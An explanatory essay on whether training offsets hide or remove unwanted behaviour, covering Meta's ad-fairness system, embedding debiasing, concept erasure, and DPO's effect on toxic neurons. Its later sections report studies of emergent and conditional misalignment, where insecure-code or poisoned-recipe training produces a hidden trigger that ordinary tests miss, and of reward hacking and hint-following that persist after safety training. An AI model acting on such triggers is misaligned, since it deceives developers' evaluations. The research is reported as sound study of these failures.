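The best-known fairness offset in commercial use is the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta, the owner of Facebook, built as part of a legal settlement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics the law protects, such as race and sex. Under the settlement, Meta stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience and added the VRS to offset disparities in how its algorithms deliver housing advertisements. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed.

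Delivery can be skewed even when an advertiser targets everyone equally. As ProPublica reported, the number of women who saw a job advertisement depended partly on how Facebook interpreted its image and text. Advertisements compete in an auction each time a user has space for one, and each advertisement's value is

bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. VRS multiplies the bid and leaves that prediction unchanged.

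Suppose a housing advertisement bids $10 and has a quality score of zero. Meta predicts that Ann will click 3% of the time and Beth 2%, so the advertisement is worth $0.30 for Ann and $0.20 for Beth. If a rival advertisement is worth $0.25 for both, only Ann sees the housing one. Multiplying the bid for Beth by 1.3 raises the housing advertisement's value for her to $0.26, so both women see it, at a higher price. Multiplying the bid for Ann by 0.8 instead lowers its value for her to $0.24, so neither woman sees it. If Ann and Beth belong to different groups, either change closes the gap between the groups.

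VRS uses a model to choose between raising and lowering bids. The model receives the latest measured disparity and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. To measure disparity, each group's share of the advertisement's impressions (single showings to a user) is compared with its eligible share, which is its share of all the advertising that the target audience received over the past 30 days. Half the sum of the absolute differences is what the settlement calls variance. If men received 40% of impressions and women 60%, and each group's eligible share was 50%, the variance would be ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep variance by sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of cases, and variance by estimated race to the same limit in 81%.

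Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS from outside by buying advertisements in pairs. They labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. Because Meta can reject unlabelled housing advertisements, they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each advertisement ran for a day on a $20 budget, aimed at a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They bought 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

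Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so VRS had less to correct. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS advertisements, which somewhat favours VRS. But the raw shift was large, as the hair advertisement's audience fell from 60–65% Black without VRS to 43–44% with it. The audience was 55–60% Black when they labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, categories where Meta applies VRS voluntarily.

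Across all the pairs, the VRS correction reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in six pairs of hair advertisements. In four of them, the advertisement run under VRS reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared. The two advertisements in a pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the difference in any one pair.

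The settlement's definition of success also allows results that few people would call fair. It counts impressions, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex if men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience. Every advertisement also counts equally towards the target, so Meta could meet the 81% requirement while exempting the largest 19%. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues describe this loophole but don't claim that Meta used it.

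Their alternative divides the budget before the auction. They ran separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people from every group, at a lower cost per person. The experiment shows that a fairer method can cost less than VRS. But they acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so this method might not always meet the settlement's limits. Meta would also have to split the budgets for housing advertisers, because the settlement bars them from using targeting options based on protected characteristics.

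Court oversight was limited to the settlement's term, which ends on 27 June 2026 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (2023). The department last updated its page on the case in January 2025, and the newest compliance report listed there dates from late 2024. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said what would happen to VRS afterwards. Unless the court extended the term, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to run VRS.

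### Equal outcomes or neutral decisions?

Whether VRS worked depends on its aim. If the aim is to show housing advertisements to different groups in fair proportion, penalising the gap addresses it directly. The penalty works even when nobody can explain the gap, which is common with neural networks, and outsiders can check the result without seeing inside the system. A developer with this aim still needs protection against levelling down, since the usual reason for wanting equal access is to give more people access. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the total number of impressions not fall.

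Others want decisions that do not depend on group membership. The complaint against Meta alleged this kind of dependence, and closing the gap between groups does not address that allegation. Suppose a lender's model takes 10 points off every woman's score. Half the women work part-time and none of the men do, and a fairness penalty leads the model to add 20 points for part-time work. Women's average adjustment is then −10 + ½ × 20 = 0, so the gap in average scores has closed. But every woman with a full-time job still loses 10 points. The offset cancels the deduction on average but not for each person, much as the length penalty did for padded and useful answers.

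A selection gap also doesn't prove that group membership drives decisions. The perfect lender had a selection gap of 20 points, and it could have made every decision by looking only at whether the applicant would repay. People who want equal outcomes may reply that women's lower repayment rate could result from past discrimination, such as lower pay, and that a lender who ignores this will perpetuate it. That is a reason to care about the selection gap, but the prediction about repayment would still be correct.

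The corrections themselves use race or sex, which is awkward for anyone who wants neutral decisions. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes. Splitting the budget uses race and sex more directly, because they determine which campaign reaches a person.

A direct test of neutrality would compare people who differ only in group membership. Such pairs are as hard to find as two answers that differ only in length, because a person's name, job and neighbourhood can all carry information about race or sex.

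## Does counter-training erase a learned bias or hide it?

Another way to test a model for neutrality is to look inside it. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and its later layers work only with those numbers. If the numbers don't depend on a person's sex, the model's decisions can't either. A fairness penalty on outputs doesn't restrict what the representation encodes, while debiasing methods try to change the representation itself.

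### Taking out the gender direction

Early work on this used word embeddings, which give each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Vectors trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", as Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2016. They measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector w points along a gender direction g, which is roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". If g has length 1, this score is the dot product w·g, and the correction

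w′ = w − (w·g) g

makes it exactly zero. They applied the correction to every word that isn't gendered by definition, as "mother" and "brother" are.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the corrected vectors for remaining gender bias. They had a clustering algorithm sort the corrected vectors of 1,000 words into two groups without gender labels. These were the 500 words with the strongest male scores in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female scores. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, which adds debiasing terms to the training loss. Those terms push gender into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop, and push neutral words away from the gender direction in the remaining numbers.

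| Accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words | Clustering | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Google News vectors, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News vectors, gender direction removed | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe vectors, ordinary training | 100% | 98.65% |
| GloVe vectors, trained with debiasing terms | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give 50%. A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how so much can survive. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction. "Nurse" is (−4, 3), "receptionist" is (−3, 2), "captain" is (4, −3) and "mechanic" is (3, −2). The correction sets every first number to zero, but the second number still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" and "mechanic". "Nurse" is now no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", another job that people associate with women. The length penalty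 failed to separate good long answers from padded ones for a similar reason.

Gonen and Goldberg worry about this more than about analogies. For example, a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer some stereotypically male words and extend that preference to other such words, without ever using "he" or "she".

### A second model that tries to guess

An adversarial loss doesn't require anyone to define a gender direction in advance, at least in principle. It trains a second model, the adversary, to guess the protected attribute from the first model's representation, and trains the first model to minimise

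prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss.

The worse the adversary does, the better the first model scores. One of the face-recognition penalties in the previous section was of this kind.

The adversarial term is only an offset, and the prediction loss can outweigh it. Suppose the two groups are the same size. An adversary that identifies the correct group with full confidence has a loss of 0, and one that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Hiding the attribute therefore improves the objective by at most 0.69λ, where λ is the term's weight. If using the attribute lowers the prediction loss by more than that, the model that minimizes the objective uses it. Even when the adversary does no better than chance, the model may still encode the attribute in a way that a stronger or differently built adversary could detect.

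Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial training to be as superficial as the other methods, but had not tested it. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, with vectors for 1,312 words trained on a single book, *Metamorphosis*. Clustering separated the most biased words with 99.4% accuracy before any debiasing, 88.9% after removing the gender direction and 66% after adversarial training. The difference is real, but the experiment was tiny. The adversarial version also had 750 more passes over the text than the other two, and Kenna did not test the same extra training without an adversary.

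### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to read

In language understanding, a bias is often a shortcut in the training data. In one common task, a model must judge whether the first of two sentences implies the second. In the usual training sets, the answer tends to be yes when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so models learn to look for overlap. They then predict that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer".

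One remedy is to train a weak model that learns little except the shortcut, then multiply the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the weak model's probability for the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut doesn't help.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested several such methods on BERT, a 2018 language model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's representation whether a pair of sentences had the overlap. They scored the probe by compression, which is how many times shorter the list of correct labels becomes when the representation is used to predict them. A score of 1 means the representation doesn't help.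 The table gives results for pairs in which the second sentence is a run of words from the first.

| Model | Compression of the bias | Accuracy on pairs where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Before training on the task | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on the task | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Most accurate debiased model | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The debiased model relied on the shortcut far less, but its representation encoded the overlap more clearly. Raising γ from 1 to 4 made the bias steadily easier to extract. In six of the seven combinations of bias and data set, better performance on the misleading examples went with a more extractable bias. But on one data set, two of the debiased models did better than the ordinary one on misleading pairs while encoding the overlap less clearly.

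This doesn't have to mean that the debiasing failed. To reject "the judge thanked the lawyer", a model probably benefits from noticing that the words are the same and the order is different. Mendelson and Belinkov say that a more extractable bias is not necessarily bad, and they studied shortcuts in data, not social prejudice. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The finding is still a problem for someone who wants a guarantee, because the training changed what the model did with the information but left it in place, where any later training could pick it up.

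### A guarantee against linear classifiers

*LEACE* (2023) takes the opposite approach and edits the representation so that no linear classifier can learn anything from it about which group a person belongs to. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. The paper proves that the edit works against all such classifiers if, and only if, it gives the groups the same average representation.

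One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. For the usual losses, which are convex, replacing everyone's output with their group's average never increases the total loss. If the groups have the same average representation, that replacement gives everyone the same output, so a classifier that ignores the representation does at least as well. LEACE makes the averages equal without any training, and it makes the smallest possible change to the representation, measured by mean squared distance.

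The paper tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, a linear classifier could recover gender from BERT's representations no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the edited representations brought the gap back up to 0.158, with an accuracy of 78.1%. The edit had removed information from the representations but had not changed the objective of predicting professions from this data.

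Equal averages over everyone don't imply equal averages within each profession. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and the numbers are reversed for 100 men. One feature of the representation is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, so its average is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To make the averages equal, the edit can subtract 0.6 from every woman's value, using whatever else in the representation encodes gender. Female nurses then have a value of 0.4, while male nurses still have a value of 1.

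| | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Women, surgeons | 20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Men, nurses | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Men, surgeons | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are now 0.2. But anyone who knows that two people are nurses can tell the woman from the man, and female nurses have moved closer to male surgeons, which makes the professions harder to tell apart.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If men and women had the same average within each profession, the overall gap between them would be (0.8 − 0.2) times the gap between nurses and surgeons. That gap is zero only if the feature no longer separates the professions. So whenever the attribute and the task are associated, an edit that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute readable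 within each task group. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos, with four image models, and the attribute remained readable within groups in all four. Their alternative equalises the averages within each group, which keeps most of the task accuracy but means that a person's gender can still be partly inferred from their profession.

The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which include nearly every neural network. Suppose a feature is −1 for half of the women, 1 for the other half and 0 for every man. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. A nonlinear classifier can square the feature, which gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. *LEACE* raises the possibility of applying the edit throughout training, but leaves open whether the model would then learn to encode the attribute in a form like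 this. It also conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

Later methods have come closer to nonlinear erasure than that conjecture might suggest, though without a comparable guarantee. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender in word vectors to near chance, and found that gender was harder to recover the fewer dimensions the edit kept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) was tested on the same kind of labelled biographies as LEACE. After erasure, three types of nonlinear probe recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They still predicted profession with 73% to 75% accuracy. On another collection of texts, one probe beat guessing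 by about 7 percentage points. *MANCE* (2026) extends this kind of test to sycophancy and safety, which matter more to chatbot developers than grammatical or demographic labels do.

Erasing a concept can also harm the performance of a model that depends on it. *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

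### Good examples as a counterweight to bad ones

Developers of chatbots seldom have a labelled attribute to erase. They have a large pile of training examples, some of which may teach bad behaviour. If a share f of the examples is bad, the average loss is

f × (average loss on bad examples) + (1 − f) × (average loss on good examples).

When the training data mixes good and bad examples, the objective is a sum of two terms, and adding good examples lowers the weight of the unwanted one. Filtering out the bad examples, as in the experiment with cheating solutions to arithmetic puzzles, removes the unwanted term altogether, but it requires finding those examples.

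The good term can offset the bad one only on prompts where both apply. For each prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives bad answers as often as the training data does. Suppose that 1,000 coding prompts are all paired with insecure code and 4,000 chat prompts are all paired with good answers. The lowest-loss model writes insecure code whenever it is asked for code and behaves well in every chat. Increasing the chat examples to 400,000 doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so the weight f has no effect on the result, just as λ had none in the length-penalty example.

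Real models don't fit their data this neatly. They generalise from one kind of prompt to another, which is why good chat data might help with code. Bad behaviour generalises too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained only to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other things, which they called emergent misalignment. Mixing in good data was one of the first remedies other researchers proposed.

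### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the remedy on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Then they asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In one condition they asked the questions plainly, and in the other they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it looks a little like the coding tasks in the training data.

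| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code-like | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, even the models trained on 90% insecure code showed almost no misalignment. With the code-like instruction, more than a fifth of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, whether insecure code made up 90% or 20% of the training data. The rate was less than three percentage points lower at 20%, roughly as expected from the arithmetic above when good and bad data come from different kinds of prompt. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code, and on a few questions, more good data increased it.

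These two data sets look very different, so a model can easily tell them apart. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored as well as the original model on a truthfulness test. They then changed the questions slightly.

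| Subject of the question | Standard version | Version about fish or the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

These rates are low, but none of the questions was a request for a recipe. The model had learned to behave badly more generally when a prompt involved fish, not just to poison fish dishes.

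This kind of masking resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, except that nobody planted it. It is also hard to test for, because a developer who doesn't know about the poisoned recipes is unlikely to think of asking about fishing trips, and one who does know would probably delete the recipes instead.

### Correcting the model afterwards

A developer can also train on good examples after the bad ones, instead of mixing them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers to the plain questions was close to zero. With the code-like instruction, it was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and most of the failures came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in either condition.

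That is a much better result than mixing gave, probably because the second stage of training has no bad examples. In a mixture, the insecure code keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour throughout training. Later correction only has to undo the habit the model has already learned, because the unwanted term is gone from the objective. The two experiments also used different amounts of good data, so the comparison is rough.

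In a more realistic setting, corrective training left more of the unwanted behavior in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that became misaligned after learning to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning. Safety training with chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

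A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look appropriate, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, 90 of about 3,000 training examples had answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in that format. When the training examples included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models gave that name at most 1% of the time. But when the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some models even gave the name when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Inoculation worked better when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or on examples that included reasoning, but the problem remained in both cases.

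All three measures often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts, and they usually lower the rate on prompts with a trigger as well. Most conversations contain no trigger, so this prevents a good deal of harm, and Dubiński and colleagues don't conclude that developers should stop using the measures. The danger is that developers will treat a test that finds no misalignment as proof that the model has none.

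### Does the correction last?

If a correction only hides a habit, further training might reveal it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They corrected it in several ways, then trained it on insecure code again.

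| Correction | Misaligned after correction | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| Reinforcement learning with bad beginnings (PEARL) | 1.02% | below 2% |

The rebound after fine-tuning is weak evidence that counter-training only hid the habit, because fine-tuning on insecure code makes an untouched model misaligned too. A cleaner test uses further training unrelated to the bad behaviour. After training on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, the misalignment from insecure code barely changed.

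A second bad habit did partly come back. He, Jiang and colleagues had also trained the model to follow planted hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning reduced the share of right answers that hints could change to wrong ones from 70.3% to 5.9%, but the unrelated reasoning examples then raised it to 11.1%. Some of this rebound may be a return to the model's original behavior, since it had followed such hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to do so. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed almost no rebound.

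PEARL, the method that held up best, is based on an explanation of why corrections tend to be shallow. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model rarely begins a bad answer, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice at recovering from one. PEARL saves bad answers from the uncorrected model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there, rewarding only the continuation. In effect, the offset applies in situations the model no longer reaches by itself. With 2,000 new examples of following hints, however, Qwen3-4B relapsed less after plain fine-tuning than after PEARL. The low rates for insecure code come from the standard questions, so they don't rule out a trigger like the one Dubiński and colleagues found.

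### Deleted or outweighed?

Behavioural tests give only indirect evidence of what has happened inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked directly inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 neurons in the part they studied, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running representation. Some of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely. Lee and colleagues found them by comparing every neuron's vector with a probe that distinguishes toxic comments from harmless ones.

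They then trained the model with DPO, using 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors and every other part of the model had hardly changed, but the toxic neurons activated less strongly. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had combined to shift the representation consistently out of the region where those neurons switch on. Lee and colleagues call this shift an "offset".

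To check this explanation, they took seven of the most toxic neurons and made the weights that determine when each one activates ten times larger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, and the model was no worse at predicting text in general. This shows that the training had left the means of producing toxic text intact, though it doesn't show that a user could bring the toxicity back with a prompt, since the experiment changed the weights directly.

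Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's KL constraint is partly responsible, because many small changes may incur a smaller penalty than deleting something outright. If they are right, the same penalty that limits the damage from a flawed reward also makes training more likely to bypass a learned behavior than to remove it. They did not test this hypothesis by varying the penalty.

Toxic neurons turned out to explain only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

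| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop explained by toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest came from small changes across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them pushed the representation away from toxicity after DPO and the others pushed it towards toxicity, so the lower score was a net result. Some of the helpful neurons were toxic neurons that had become less active, and others pointed away from toxicity and had become more active. Copying only the helpful changes into the original models lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and in two of the four models by more.

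Yang and colleagues disagree with the earlier work about where the correction is, but their account is, if anything, further from deletion. In these models, training reduced toxicity by shifting the balance between opposing vectors that barely changed themselves.

Other training methods may work differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods, including DPO and GRPO, across three families of open models. The internal changes varied with both the method and the model, even though all six methods train for preferred behaviour. GRPO and KTO made the difference between preferred and rejected answers easier for a linear probe to detect. Without examining the internals of the trained model, a developer who uses one of these methods can't assume that toxic text is bypassed, as it was in GPT-2, or that it has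 been removed.

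## What happens when the unwanted term itself is removed?

Counter-training changes a model that has already learned a bad habit. Developers can also go back to the objective and delete the term that caused the habit. This is easiest when the term is a separate part of a formula, like the length factor that many developers have dropped from GRPO. The formula that ranked Facebook posts also had a separate term like this.

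### Points for an angry face

In early 2018, Facebook began ranking News Feed posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score that gave points for what people did with a post. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "love", "haha" or "angry" 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a substantial comment 30, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on internal documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

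Facebook valued emoji reactions because they take slightly more effort than a like. But in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation.

Facebook also had an offset. When its software classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score, which usually moved the post far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. Such a score would have to be halved 20 times to fall below 1,000.

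To see how the weight and the offset interact, suppose a harmless post gets 100 likes and an inflammatory one gets 30 likes and 40 angry reactions. If we ignore comments and closeness, the harmless post scores 100.

| Points per angry reaction | Inflammatory post | Inflammatory post, score halved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 230 | 115 |
| 4 | 190 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 45 |
| 0 | 30 | 15 |

At 5 points, the inflammatory post ranks higher even after the demotion. At 4, the demotion puts the harmless post first, but only if the software has identified the inflammatory post as harmful. At 1.5 or less, the harmless post comes first even without the demotion.

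Facebook used each of these four weights in turn. It cut the weight of anger to four likes in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019 it dropped a proposal for a further cut at the last moment, and in 2020 it reduced the weight to one and a half likes, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. The cut to zero was planned for around 1 October 2020. (The accounts don't quite fit together. The Week describes the 2018 cut as a change to anger, but Metz reports that all the reactions still had equal weights in December 2019.)

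A staff member attributed the earlier hesitation to caution about treating some emotions differently from others. In the end, staff were choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5, and they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give the inflammatory post 50 points, so it would have ranked second with either weight.

After the anger weight fell to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. People were just as active on Facebook as before. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) also reports that giving anger reactions less influence reduced misinformation and graphic content, although it may be describing the same internal tests. None of these accounts includes the size of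 the reductions. The October overhaul also changed the weights of other reactions and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments, so the change to the anger weight may not explain the whole improvement.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger. All the emoji reactions had the same fivefold weight, and people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts. The rarity of "angry" may help explain why Facebook lost so little by removing its weight, but it doesn't show that the weight was harmless. Ranking depends on the differences between posts, and a reaction that is rare overall can still decide the position of the posts that attract most of it.

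Setting one emoji's weight to zero would not have removed the incentive to post negative or provocative content, because other parts of the score could still favour the same posts. A Facebook memo from November 2018 found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, and comments were among the most heavily weighted interactions. European political parties told the company that its emphasis on resharing rewarded provocative content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

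Facebook later made a larger cut when it removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of political posts. Stray and colleagues report that visits to the site fell by 0.18% and angry reactions by more than half. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined.

Removing a term for only one kind of post still requires detecting those posts. Facebook's ranking included a term that gave posts credit for "downstream" sharing, roughly the further sharing they were expected to set off. The company had already removed this term for posts that its software classified as civic or health-related. An undated internal plan called for removing it for all posts, because the civic classifier missed too much in many countries at risk of conflict. A demotion that relied on the same classifier would have missed the same posts.

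### Predicting illness instead of cost

The unwanted part of a predictive system's objective may be the quantity the system is trained to predict. Many US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which they treated as a measure of need.

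Obermeyer and colleagues compared the medical records of Black and White patients who had the same program score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients at a given score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

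To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients in line were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The bias came from using cost as a measure of illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

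Standard fairness penalties would have worked poorly here. A penalty on differences in prediction error would have had almost nothing to correct, and one on differences in selection rates would have made the problem worse by reducing the number of Black patients selected. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so their selection rate was already higher than average.

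A developer could instead add $1,801 to every Black patient's predicted cost. But the gap falls to $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses, so even the right average correction is uncertain. A flat sum would also give patients with excellent access to care the same correction as patients with hardly any.

Obermeyer and colleagues tried changing the target. They trained new predictors on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table compares patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

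| Quantity predicted | Black share of highest-risk patients | Share of all costs these patients generated |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%. It was worse at finding expensive patients, which is a loss because these schemes aim partly to save money. The 26.7% share is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the simulation started from the original program's scores and used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance.

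The hospital already had a way to offset the scores, because doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have given 26.9%, and choosing by predicted conditions alone would have given 29.2%. In this case, changing the prediction target would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' review did.

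The new target is still a proxy. It counts only conditions in medical records, so it may miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor, and some of the original bias could remain.

### A habit that outlived its reward

Changing a ranking formula's weights changes its behavior immediately, and Obermeyer and colleagues trained their new predictors from scratch. But language models often inherit habits from earlier models, so removing a reward may not be enough to remove the behavior it encouraged.

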